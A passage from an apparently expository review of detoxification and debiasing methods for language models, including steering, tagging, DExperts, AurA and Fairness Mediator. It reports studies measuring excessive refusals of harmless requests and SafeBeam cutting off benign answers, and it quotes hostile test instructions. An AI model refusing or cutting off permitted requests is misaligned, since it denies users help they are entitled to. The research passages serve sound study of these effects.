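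They then steered each model by finding the direction in its internal activations that best separates toxic from harmless text, and pushing the activations away from the toxic side during generation. This works best if the toxicity direction does not overlap with the directions for other concepts, because otherwise the push also disturbs those concepts. Li and colleagues found that classifiers could detect toxicity from the activations more accurately when the model's training data included 4chan. The table compares toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from two datasets, and the loss on ordinary web text.

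| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

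Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the C4 model. With steering, it was less toxic at every strength, but medium and strong steering also damaged it more. It is fairer to compare the models at similar losses, such as the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) and the C4 model with strong steering (2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, so its advantage depends on the test.

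The model with 10% 4chan data was also less toxic after training on an AI model's preferences between answers, scoring 27.5 on ToxiGen compared with 38.9 for the C4 model. With ordinary fine-tuning, the difference was less than two points. Toxicity after steering rose again when the share of 4chan data went above 10%.

Li and colleagues conclude that developers should not assume that removing bad data improves a model. Their evidence supports this for small models that the developer controls. Keeping toxic training data and relying on steering is riskier for a model with public weights, because anyone can switch off the steering and use the more toxic model underneath. They scored toxicity with Perspective and did not report results by dialect, so it remains unknown whether keeping toxic text also preserves a model's ability to understand and write AAE.

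### Tagging harmful text

Tagging lets a model learn from harmful text while also learning that the text is harmful. In a simple version that Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed in 2023, developers put the toxicity score in front of each training text and later put "toxicity: 0" in front of the user's prompt. When Li and colleagues tried this, the ToxiGen score fell from 41.4 to 22.0, but the RealToxicityPrompts score fell only from 31.2 to 28.3.

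Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used tags in a different way. Classifiers rated web texts for harmfulness, and a program scattered a special warning token through the harmful ones, at 5% of the positions in each text. The model learned to predict this token in harmful passages. A decoding method called SafeBeam then uses those predictions:

1. Extend each unfinished reply with several possible next tokens.
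2. For each extended reply, calculate the probability that the warning token would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest probabilities.
4. Keep the most likely of the remaining replies, and repeat.

Maini and colleagues also rewrote harmful texts with explanations, and added refusals and moral lessons based on the worst ones. They measured attack success, the share of harmful requests a model complied with, after further training on harmless mathematics problems. Such training can weaken earlier safety training.

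| Training data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest texts | 43.8% |
| Safest texts and rewritten harmful ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe, probably because its training data contained too few harmful requests for it to learn to recognize them. Tags had to be included from the start, since adding them only during later fine-tuning left attack success at about 30%. These figures are only indirect evidence about toxicity because attack success covers many kinds of harm, and a model that refuses to help with fraud may still write hateful text.

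Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained similar models on safe text first and introduced the rewritten and tagged texts after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. A fourth model saw only safe text. With ordinary decoding, that model was the least safe before any fine-tuning, and introducing the other texts at 20% or 60% worked best. With SafeBeam, including the tags from the beginning worked best. The two studies share several researchers, datasets and a model design, so they are not independent confirmation of each other.

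A model can also become safer by refusing too much. To check for this, Maini and colleagues sent each model 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and had GPT-4o-mini sort the replies into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. They report a modest loss of helpfulness from excessive refusals in the introduction, but no apparent loss in the results section. Sam and colleagues added a category for replies that SafeBeam cuts off when the warning token appears, because otherwise a system could stop answering harmless questions without being counted as refusing.

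### Steering with an expert and an anti-expert

Filtering and tagging both mean training the model again. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, steered a finished model with the help of two others, which can be smaller. The expert is a language model with extra training on harmless comments, and the anti-expert has extra training on toxic ones. At each step, all three models give every possible next word a logit, the raw number that softmax turns into a probability. DExperts combines them:

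new logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

The number α sets the strength of the steering. One of the paper's examples is the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where "her" leads toward violence and "his" could lead to "his coat". With invented logits, α = 2 and only these two words to choose from, the calculation is:

| | "her" | "his" |
|---|---|---|
| Base logit | 2.0 | 1.0 |
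| Expert logit | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Anti-expert logit | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| New logit | 2.0 + 2 × (1.0 − 2.0) = 0 | 1.0 + 2 × (1.5 − 1.0) = 2.0 |
| Probability before | 73% | 27% |
| Probability after | 12% | 88% |

Neither word is offensive, so a word list would have missed the problem. The expert matters because it was trained on the same kind of online comments as the anti-expert, so patterns they share, such as informal spelling, cancel out in the subtraction. When Liu and colleagues used the base model in place of the expert, the output became more toxic and less fluent.

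In a test of DExperts, a large version of GPT-2 generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. DExperts reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 52.0% to 12.8%. Perplexity, measured by a larger model, rose from 25.5 to 32.4, but human raters found the output as fluent as the original model's. DExperts still reduced toxicity substantially when its expert and anti-expert were each trained on only about 650 comments.

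### The 2026 replication

Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar repeated the test in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (May 2026), using the smallest version of GPT-2 and one 20-token continuation per prompt. DExperts with α = 1.5 reduced the share of continuations scoring 0.5 or more on Perspective from 4.2% without steering to zero.

This is good evidence that the method still works on the model it was designed for, but it does not mean the risk is zero. Liu's figure of 12.8% over 25 attempts corresponds to a chance of at least 0.5% per continuation. Surana and colleagues did not specify how many prompts they used, and at that rate a small sample could easily contain no failures.

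The average reply time rose from about 0.2 to 2 seconds. DExperts runs three models of the same size here, which would account for a threefold slowdown if they ran one after another. The rest probably comes from the implementation, so a more efficient one should be considerably faster. Even a threefold slowdown would matter to a company with millions of users, although a small expert and anti-expert add relatively little computation to a large base model.

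Surana and colleagues then tested DExperts on ToxiGen prompts, which contain implicit hate speech, and 1.5% of the continuations scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. They interpret this as a weakness of DExperts against implicit hate. But they did not run GPT-2 without steering on these prompts, so the result doesn't show how much DExperts helped. The true failure rate may also be higher than 1.5%, since Perspective misses most implicit hate.

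They also report that difficult prompts slowed the system down, citing an average of 3.2 seconds for replies to ToxiGen prompts. But these replies could be 30 tokens long instead of 20, which by itself would raise the time from 2 to about 3 seconds.

Surana and colleagues describe the quality of their replication's output as acceptable but report neither perplexity nor human ratings. They had lowered α from 2.0 and added a penalty for repeated words because the first outputs were repetitive, which suggests that quality was a problem. Liu's results remain the better evidence on quality.

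### Damage to AAE and identity terms

A labeling bias could also pass into a model's writing through this formula. DExperts learns from the human toxicity labels in Civil Comments. If annotators marked too many harmless AAE comments as toxic, the anti-expert will give AAE words higher logits than the expert does. With α = 2, a logit difference of 0.5 cuts the odds of such a word by a factor of e, or about 2.7, each time it could appear. Neither Liu's paper nor the replication breaks down its main results by dialect, but there is evidence from similar methods.

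Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2, all based on Civil Comments:

- DAPT trains the model further on harmless comments.
- PPLM adjusts the model's internal activations during generation, guided by a toxicity classifier.
- GeDi shifts next-word probabilities with the help of a second, smaller language model.
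- Output filtering generates ten replies and keeps the least toxic one.

They measured perplexity on harmless tweets in AAE, on versions of the same tweets in WAE, and on 1,000 harmless tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Because the AAE and WAE tweets had the same content, subject matter can't explain differences in perplexity between them. PPLM made perplexity 2.1 times as high on the WAE tweets but 4.3 times as high on the tweets that mentioned minorities. DAPT and GeDi also raised perplexity more on the AAE tweets and the tweets that mentioned minorities than on the WAE tweets. Output filtering doesn't change the model's probabilities, so its effects don't show up in perplexity.

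Stronger steering widened the gap. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on WAE before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest GeDi setting tested. Such a model would be useless for AAE, so this result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its likely size in a working product.

Crowdworkers also compared each detoxified model with the original on 50 prompts in African American English (AAE) and 50 in White-Aligned English (WAE). They rated the detoxified output lower on topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in AAE. All four methods tended to change the subject. When a prompt was about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, GeDi's continuation was relevant for the WAE version and nonsensical for the AAE version.

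Xu and colleagues blame the labels, because comments in AAE or about minorities are marked as toxic too often. This is plausible, given how annotators judged the Founta tweets, but the team did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels. Some of the damage may instead come from training the methods on website comments and testing them on tweets, since any such change may do more harm when a model already handles AAE poorly. Running DExperts once with the original labels and once with labels checked by AAE speakers would separate the two explanations.

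## AUROC adaptation: damping the neurons that respond to toxic text

AUROC adaptation (AurA) changes the model itself once, without further training or the two extra models that DExperts needs at every step of generation. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, based it on the observation that some neurons respond more strongly to toxic sentences than to harmless ones. A neuron is a single unit of the network that adds up its weighted inputs and passes on one number. AurA weakens each of these neurons according to how well its output distinguishes toxic sentences from harmless ones.

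### From sentences to damping factors

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences through the model. Suau and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw released in 2018.
2. For each neuron, record the highest value it reaches on any token of each sentence, before the network applies its nonlinear function.
3. Treat these 2,500 values as toxicity scores and compute the neuron's AUROC.
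4. If the AUROC is above 0.5, multiply the neuron's output by a factor α. Leave all other neurons alone.

α = 1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)

Pairing each of the 500 toxic sentences with each of the 2,000 harmless ones gives a million pairs. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.9 reaches a higher value on the toxic sentence in 900,000 of them. Its factor is 1 − 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2, so it passes on a fifth of its usual output. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half, and one with 0.51 keeps 98%. In the models that Suau and colleagues tested, the lowest factors were between about 0.2 and 0.3, so the best neurons had an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9.

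AUROC adaptation counts every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 as an expert. This definition is broad, since a neuron unrelated to toxicity will score above 0.5 about half the time. But with this many sentences, chance typically moves the AUROC by only about 0.01, so damping such a neuron reduces its output by about 2%.

AurA adds nothing to the cost of running the model, because a developer can build the factors into the weights. A neuron with weights w and bias b turns an input x into w·x + b, and

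α × (w·x + b) = (αw)·x + αb.

Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. On the input (1, 0.5), it gives 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Multiplying the stored weights and bias by a factor of 0.2 changes them to 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, so the same input gives 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. The drawback is that this weakens the neuron for all text, including recipes and history essays.

### Zeroing and constant damping

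AurA builds on earlier work in which some of the same researchers made a model write about a chosen concept by fixing the values of its expert neurons. They reported, without publishing measurements, that setting those neurons to zero did not remove a concept. In 2024, they measured two simpler methods alongside AurA. Det-zero sets the k best experts to zero, and Damp multiplies them by the same constant. The table gives their results for MPT-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

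| Method | Neurons changed | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.333 | 5.98 |
| Det-zero | Best k | 1.1 times lower | +0.06 |
| Det-zero | All above 0.5 | Not reported | Above 1,000 |
| Damp, best constant | Best k | 2.3 times lower | +0.92 |
| Damp, best constant | All above 0.5 | Not reported | Above 1,000 |
| AurA | All above 0.5 | 1.8 times lower | +0.34 |

With Det-zero, a small k has little effect, while a k above about 2,000 raises both perplexity and toxicity. Damp can change about 4,000 neurons at a constant of 0.5 without this harm, but the developer has to search for both numbers for every model. AurA needs no search because the AUROC determines which neurons to change and by how much. It can include every neuron above 0.5 without severely damaging the model because most of them are barely above that value.

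The tuned version of Damp is less convenient than AurA, but it reduced toxicity further on MPT-7B, with a larger increase in perplexity. A developer who works with only one model may find the tuning worthwhile.

Suau and colleagues also ran Damp five times on random sets of neurons. Perplexity got worse and toxicity hardly changed. This matters because a badly damaged model can also look less toxic. They ran the control only with Damp, but AurA weakens the same experts, so the conclusion probably applies to AurA too.

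### Results on seven models

The toxicity figures come from 5,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. They are the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, as in Gehman's original test. Zero-shot accuracy is the average over five tests of common sense and general knowledge.

| Model | Toxicity: original | Det-zero | AurA | Perplexity: original | Det-zero | AurA | Accuracy: original | Det-zero | AurA |
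|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 29.07 | 28.90 | 28.11 | 0.389 | 0.388 | 0.389 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.480 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 7.63 | 0.571 | 0.568 | 0.569 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 | 0.479 | 0.482 | 0.466 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.240 | 5.72 | 5.78 | 5.98 | 0.552 | 0.546 | 0.542 |
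| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 | 0.529 | 0.489 | 0.531 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 | 0.573 | 0.569 | 0.572 |

AurA cut toxicity by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2 and raised perplexity by less than 1 on every model except Llama 2. On GPT2-XL, it did slightly better than DExperts, which reached 0.321 with a perplexity of 30.55.

Zeroing did better on Mistral-7B and Llama 2. On Llama 2, however, it lowered average accuracy by four points and reduced correct answers on the trivia test TriviaQA from 49.0% to 31.8%, which is a good reason to prefer AurA for that model. The case for AurA is much weaker on Mistral-7B, where zeroing left less toxicity and a lower perplexity than AurA. Average accuracy there fell by only 0.4 points, although TriviaQA fell by 6.5 points.

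Unlike the other five, these two models use SwiGLU, a newer design that multiplies the outputs of paired neurons. If AurA halves both outputs in a pair, their product falls to roughly a quarter. This may be why AurA raised perplexity most on these two models, but Suau and colleagues leave the design's effect an open question.

Some individual scores also changed much more under AurA than the average did. Falcon-7B's average accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, but its TriviaQA score fell from 38.2% to 22.7%, while its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by 5.4 points. Part of the TriviaQA drop comes from the scoring, which requires an exact match. The modified model tends to reply "The Orioles come from Baltimore" where the original replies "Baltimore". When the researchers accepted longer answers that contained the original model's answer, the drop shrank from 15.5 points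 to about 9. They attribute at least half of the drop to wordiness, but these figures imply about 40%, so a real loss of knowledge, or of access to it, remains.

### Hostile prompts and human judges

Suau and colleagues tested AurA on Falcon-7B-instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, using 11 friendly instructions of the kind a system prompt might contain and 12 hostile ones of the kind a malicious user might write. With no instruction, AurA reduced the model's toxicity from 0.385 to 0.175, a factor of 2.20. The friendly instructions reduced it by an average factor of 1.28 without AurA and 2.35 with it, so most of the combined reduction came from AurA.

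The instruction "Complete the text, but don't say anything nice" raised toxicity to 0.684, and AurA brought it down to 0.272. With 10 of the 12 hostile instructions, the modified model was less toxic than the original model with no instruction. The exceptions asked for "foolish" and "unethical" text. One, which asked for the words of a combative, unethical and foolish person, gave 0.767 without AurA and 0.697 with it. AurA can only weaken neurons that respond to the kind of text in its sample, and the researchers suggest that the Jigsaw sentences do not fully cover foolish and unethical text.

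The automatic scores need a separate check because the classifier that produces them isn't independent of AurA. Suau and colleagues replaced Perspective with an open classifier based on RoBERTa so that others could reproduce their results. They wanted to avoid overlap with the data used to identify the neurons, but this classifier was itself trained on Jigsaw's 2018, 2019 and 2020 collections. AurA and the classifier are therefore based on much the same definition of toxicity.

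Human raters compared continuations with and without AurA for 100 prompts on each of the seven models, with five raters per pair. On average, they judged the AurA version less toxic in 35% of comparisons and the original less toxic in 14%, with no difference in the rest. But they also found the AurA version less coherent with the prompt in 32% of comparisons and more coherent in 14%. On Llama 2, they found it less coherent in 50% and more coherent in 7%. The rise of one or two points in perplexity on Wikipedia barely reflects this loss of coherence.

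### Neurons that detect and neurons that produce

A neuron can respond to toxic text without helping to generate it. In *Redefining Experts* (2025), Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues argued that AurA does not distinguish between these two roles. If some of its experts only help the model recognize toxic text, weakening them could make the model worse at that and at language in general, without making its output less toxic.

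Part of their evidence is that most experts are weak. In Mistral, 23.0% of neurons had an AUROC above 0.5, but only 9.5% were above 0.55. In Llama 3.1, the shares were 18.6% and 7.1%. They also grouped the combined activations of whole layers into two clusters, which separated toxic from harmless comments with an AUROC of about 0.63, compared with about 0.55 for their neuron-based measure.

Neither result counts heavily against AurA. The low threshold matters little because AurA dampens weaker experts less, and a neuron with an AUROC of 0.55 keeps 90% of its output. A typical neuron is also the wrong comparison because AurA relies most on the best ones, which reached 0.85 or more in the original tests.

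Their alternative, EigenShift, works on the model's final layer, which turns the last internal state h into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. If W is that layer's weight matrix, the logits are W × h. EigenShift has three steps:

1. Factor the matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, a standard method called singular value decomposition. Each column of V is a direction in the internal state, and the matching number in Σ sets how strongly that direction affects the choice of token.
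2. Collect internal states from just before the model writes toxic and harmless tokens. For each direction, subtract the average activation for harmless tokens from the average for toxic ones.
3. Take the k directions with the largest differences, multiply their numbers in Σ by a constant below 1, and rebuild W.

AurA selects neurons by how they respond when the model reads toxic sentences, while EigenShift uses the moments just before the model writes toxic words. Shaik and colleagues compared the two methods on five models. They apparently counted toxic continuations individually, so the toxicity figures below are lower than those in the earlier table.

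| Model | Toxicity: original | AurA | EigenShift | Perplexity: original | AurA | EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 8.8% | 8.1% | 8.0% | 22.1 | 20.6 | 22.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 9.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 9.0 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| MPT-7B | 11.1% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 6.8 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2 | 11.1% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 6.2 | 19.3 | 9.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 6.3 | 8.3 | 9.9 |

EigenShift achieved both lower toxicity and lower perplexity than AurA only on MPT-7B. On the other four models, the method that left less toxicity had higher perplexity. Shaik and colleagues combine toxicity and perplexity in a single score that favors EigenShift on every model except MPT-7B. That exception arose because they miscalculated AurA's toxicity reduction on MPT-7B as 99.75% instead of 75%.

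AurA's perplexity on Llama 2 is 19.3 here but 7.96 in the original paper, and the difference is not explained. Det-zero and Damp did far worse, with perplexities in the hundreds or higher. Suau's team got similarly high perplexities when they applied either method to every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5, so Shaik's team probably did not tune k.

EigenShift is also less selective than it sounds, since its result on Llama 2 comes from setting a quarter of the directions (1,024 of 4,096) to zero. With the milder constant of 0.9, which Shaik and colleagues recommend as a starting point, perplexity did not change but toxicity fell only from 11.1% to 9.0%.

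The AurA experiments offer a better test of the objection. Weakening the experts reduced toxic output, while weakening random neurons did not. If the experts only detected toxicity, weakening them should not have changed what the model writes, so at least some of them must contribute to toxic writing, directly or indirectly.

AurA may also reduce toxicity indirectly, by making the model less able to detect that a prompt is abusive and so less likely to continue in the same tone. If this were the whole explanation, AurA should help most with toxic prompts, but it reduced toxicity proportionally more for non-toxic ones. On Mistral-7B, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 0.738 to 0.486 for toxic prompts, and from 0.283 to 0.088 for non-toxic ones. The difference remains when these figures are converted to rates per continuation, which fell by factors of roughly 2 and 3.6.

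The other half of the objection, that AurA makes a model worse at recognizing toxicity, is still untested. Suau and colleagues found that AurA made toxic comments much less predictable to the model. For Mistral-7B, for example, perplexity on Jigsaw's identity-based hate rose from 150 to 299. But a model can assign a text low probability and still classify it correctly. Shaik and colleagues checked general knowledge after EigenShift, but did not test whether any modified model could label toxic comments. Someone who wants to use the same model for writing and moderation should run that test first.

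*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) gives some support to their doubts about single neurons, though it examined a different method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After this training, how much a neuron's activation had changed did not correlate with how closely the neuron matched a direction for toxicity. Training can apparently make a model less toxic through small changes across many neurons, without singling out the most toxic ones. It remains unclear how well deliberately targeting those neurons works.

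### From damping to steering

AurA can only move a neuron's output toward zero, which may be a value the neuron rarely takes. Suppose a neuron averages 5 on toxic sentences and 3 on harmless ones, and AurA gives it a factor of 0.5. On toxic text it now averages 2.5, which is lower than its usual value on either kind. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, proposed to aim for the harmless values instead. Their method, Linear-AcT, replaces each activation a with

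ω × a + β,

and chooses ω and β so that the activations on toxic sentences match those on harmless ones as closely as possible. AurA is the special case in which β is zero and ω is the damping factor. Linear-AcT also has a strength setting between 0 and 1, while AurA's strength is fixed.

The team, which included several of AurA's inventors, compared the two on 1,000 prompts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge.

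| Model | Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| Gemma2-2B | AurA | 2.12% | 14.18 | 53.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| Llama3-8B | AurA | 1.90% | 9.52 | 65.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

Linear-AcT removed more toxicity on both models, especially on Gemma2-2B, but it lowered MMLU scores by one to two points, while AurA barely lowered them. AurA is a reasonable choice for a developer who cares more about keeping the model's knowledge than about removing the last percent of toxic output.

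Linear-AcT fits its formula one layer at a time, so it can't account for how changing one layer affects later ones. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced LinEAS, which trains the formulas for all layers together and needs only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. On Gemma2-2B, LinEAS reduced toxic continuations from 4.00% to 0.73%, compared with 1.60% for Linear-AcT trained on the same 64 sentences. On DeepSeek-7B, the two methods performed about equally. LinEAS took about nine minutes to train, compared with 16 seconds for Linear-AcT.

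LinEAS can also learn to leave most activations unchanged. On Qwen-7B, changing about 1% of them reduced toxicity as much as changing all of them, and perplexity and MMLU improved. AurA weakens a much larger share of neurons, most of them slightly, so this result suggests that many of AurA's changes are unnecessary. But the study did not include AurA, and its toxicity scores come from the same classifier trained on Jigsaw data.

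Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, went further and changed at most 100 activations. Their method, AUSteer, takes matched pairs of good and bad answers and counts how often an activation is higher for the good one. This resembles an AUROC, except that it compares each answer only with its partner. AUSteer then multiplies the most consistent activations by a number that depends on this count. Unlike AurA, it can strengthen activations that are higher for good answers as well as weaken those that are higher for bad ones. Feng and colleagues found that strengthening useful activations worked better than suppressing unhelpful ones.

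On toxic prompts, AUSteer's detoxification score for Qwen3-8B was 81.7, compared with 78.1 for the best of three other steering methods. On Gemma2-9B, AUSteer and one of the other methods both scored 99.3, so there was little room for improvement. AurA was not among the methods compared. When Feng and colleagues chose activations at random, average accuracy on reasoning tasks fell from 84.0% to 79.1%, but they did not report this control for toxicity.

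All these methods can still change harmless text, because they apply the same rule whatever the model is writing. Suau and colleagues had suggested intervening only when needed, and *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) similarly adjusts the strength of the intervention to the input. One version learns the strength together with the LinEAS formulas. Without a penalty for moving activations away from their original values, this joint training failed because the learned strength went to nearly 1 for every input, which made the method the same as ordinary LinEAS. Adding the penalty solved the problem.

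### Models that also read images

In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) applied AurA's damping factor to multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They used it in the layers that process images and text together. To find the neurons to damp, they built a set of 2,163 pairs of toxic and non-toxic answers to images.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of harmful answers fell from 45.0% to 4.5%. The test's 13 categories include fraud, financial advice and political lobbying, so most of this harm is not toxicity. In the hate speech category, the share fell from 40% to 4% with ordinary images and to 8% with images that also contained hostile text. Each category has only about 24 examples, so one answer changes a category's share by about four points.

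The model refused only 0.2% of requests, so it did not achieve this by refusing to answer. A rival method that rewrites images as text refused 40.7%. The model's score on a general test of image understanding fell from 25.1 to 23.4.

Wang and colleagues applied AurA damping factors learned from text alone to LLaVA. The share of harmful answers was 6%, the same as with SGM on these examples. But 161 of the 313 answers were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 with SGM, and the model kept only 79% of its image-understanding score, compared with 93% with SGM. Damping factors learned from one kind of input can therefore seriously damage a model's performance on another, and a toxicity score alone does not measure that damage.

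### Dialect and identity terms

African American English (AAE) also differs from the Wikipedia comments that supplied AurA's labels. None of the main experiments on AurA, Linear-AcT, LinEAS, EigenShift, AUSteer or SGM include results for AAE or for harmless mentions of identity groups. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a low refusal rate does not measure false positives on harmless discussions of sensitive topics, and they leave the effects on fairness to future work. Suau's perplexity test on identity-based hate doesn't cover harmless mentions either, because all the comments in it are hateful.

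There is reason for concern, since Dixon and colleagues found that "gay" was heavily over-represented among toxic Wikipedia comments. A rough calculation suggests that a neuron for one such word would lose little, however. If a neuron is either on or off, its AUROC is

0.5 + (share of toxic sentences that activate it − share of harmless sentences that activate it) ÷ 2.

At the rates in Dixon's data, "gay" would appear in about 15 of the 500 toxic sentences and 5 of the 2,000 harmless ones. A neuron that responded only to this word would have an AUROC of about 0.514 and keep 97% of its output, because the word is too rare to make the neuron a good detector of toxicity in general.

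Swear words are far more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones. If a neuron for swearing responds to 200 of the 500 toxic sentences and 40 of the 2,000 harmless ones, its AUROC is 0.69 and AurA cuts its output by 38%. AurA may therefore do more harm to dialects and styles in which such words are ordinary than to discussions of gay people. Weakening a neuron for "ass" would make a model worse at predicting or writing a harmless African American English sentence such as "I saw his ass yesterday". Real neurons respond to mixtures of features, and small changes can add up across layers, so only an experiment can show how large either effect is.

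Adjusting the steering strength for each input would not necessarily help. If the system that sets the strength was trained on the same labels, it could misclassify harmless AAE as toxic and apply the strongest steering to it.

The perplexity test that Xu and colleagues ran on four other detoxification methods would also work for AurA with little change. If AurA raised perplexity more on AAE than on white-aligned English, the problem would be unusually easy to correct, because AurA needs only 2,500 labeled sentences. AAE speakers could check that many labels by hand, and a developer could then recompute the damping factors without retraining the model.

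## Reducing stereotyped answers in generative models

Damping the neurons that respond to abusive language does little to prevent polite answers that warn users about some people more than others. Safety training has made openly prejudiced replies rarer, so researchers now look for stereotypes with tasks in which a model can favor one group without stating a prejudice.

### Stereotypes in polite models

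One task for measuring stereotyped answers is adapted from the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can. Psychologists compare their speed on pairings that fit a stereotype with their speed on pairings that contradict it. In the version for language models, the model gets two names, such as Ben and Julia, and writes one of them next to each word on a list. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the score as the sum of the shares of stereotyped pairings in the two word categories, minus 1. A score of zero means no overall preference. If a model puts Ben next to 80% of the career words and Julia next to 90% of the home words, its score is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7.

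In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a word association test to ten models with safety training. All ten had positive average bias scores in every category, and the highest averages were for race (0.61) and socioeconomic status (0.56). Stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. This correlation doesn't prove that the associations cause the choices, but it suggests that the test measures something that matters to patients.

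Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, measured how much reasoning a model wrote before answering instead of what it answered. They counted the tokens in its intermediate steps, much as psychologists time people's responses. The model sorted names one at a time under two different instructions. The first was to put men's names under "career" and women's under "family", and the second was to do the reverse. In their illustration, sorting "Steve" takes 64 reasoning tokens under the first instruction and 192 under the second.

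The study covered ten pairs of associations and 20 prompt wordings, with 12,920 requests to each commercial model. Four of the five models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) used significantly more tokens on most tests when the instruction contradicted the usual association. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed the pattern on race and gender but followed it on three less sensitive topics. Lee and Lai think Claude's safety mechanisms flagged or rejected the sensitive pairings.

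Token counts are harder to interpret than answers. The instruction specifies the correct category, so a model can sort every name correctly and still show the pattern. Two of the ten tests paired flowers and insects, or musical instruments and weapons, with pleasant and unpleasant words, and a difference there would not be prejudice. The extra tokens may only mean that a pairing is unfamiliar. If Lee and Lai are right about Claude, a model can also use extra tokens on a stereotype because its training discourages stereotypes. The study is good evidence that these associations affect how models process a task, but weaker evidence that the models treat people unequally.

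Reasoning does not reliably remove stereotyped associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that turning reasoning on lowers some bias scores, while Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction.

### Fairness Mediator

Around 2020, researchers began applying adversarial training, already used with classifiers, to small dialogue models. They trained an adversary to predict from a reply whether the conversation was about a man or a woman, and trained the dialogue model to make this prediction harder. A good reply to a message about someone's sister may need the word "she", so the training should penalize stereotyped signs of gender but not ordinary ones such as pronouns.

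Training a large model in this way is expensive. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Mediator*, leave the model's weights alone and change its activations while it answers. For religion, for example, their method works as follows:

1. ChatGPT lists up to 100 concepts that stereotypes link to religious groups, such as violence, and writes ten sentences about each that end with a group's name. Removing the name leaves prompts such as "The violence was carried out by a".
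2. The researchers run these 1,000 prompts through the model. They record the probability of each group's name as the next word, along with the output of every MLP layer, the part of the network that seems to store many factual associations.
3. For each layer, they train a small network, the prober, to predict the group probabilities from the layer's output.
4. They select the layers with the most accurate probers, 9 of 32 in the smaller models.
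5. When the model answers a question, a program adjusts the output of each selected layer until its prober predicts nearly equal probabilities for all groups.

The program measures how far the n groups are from equal with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

distance = sum over groups of p × log(n × p)

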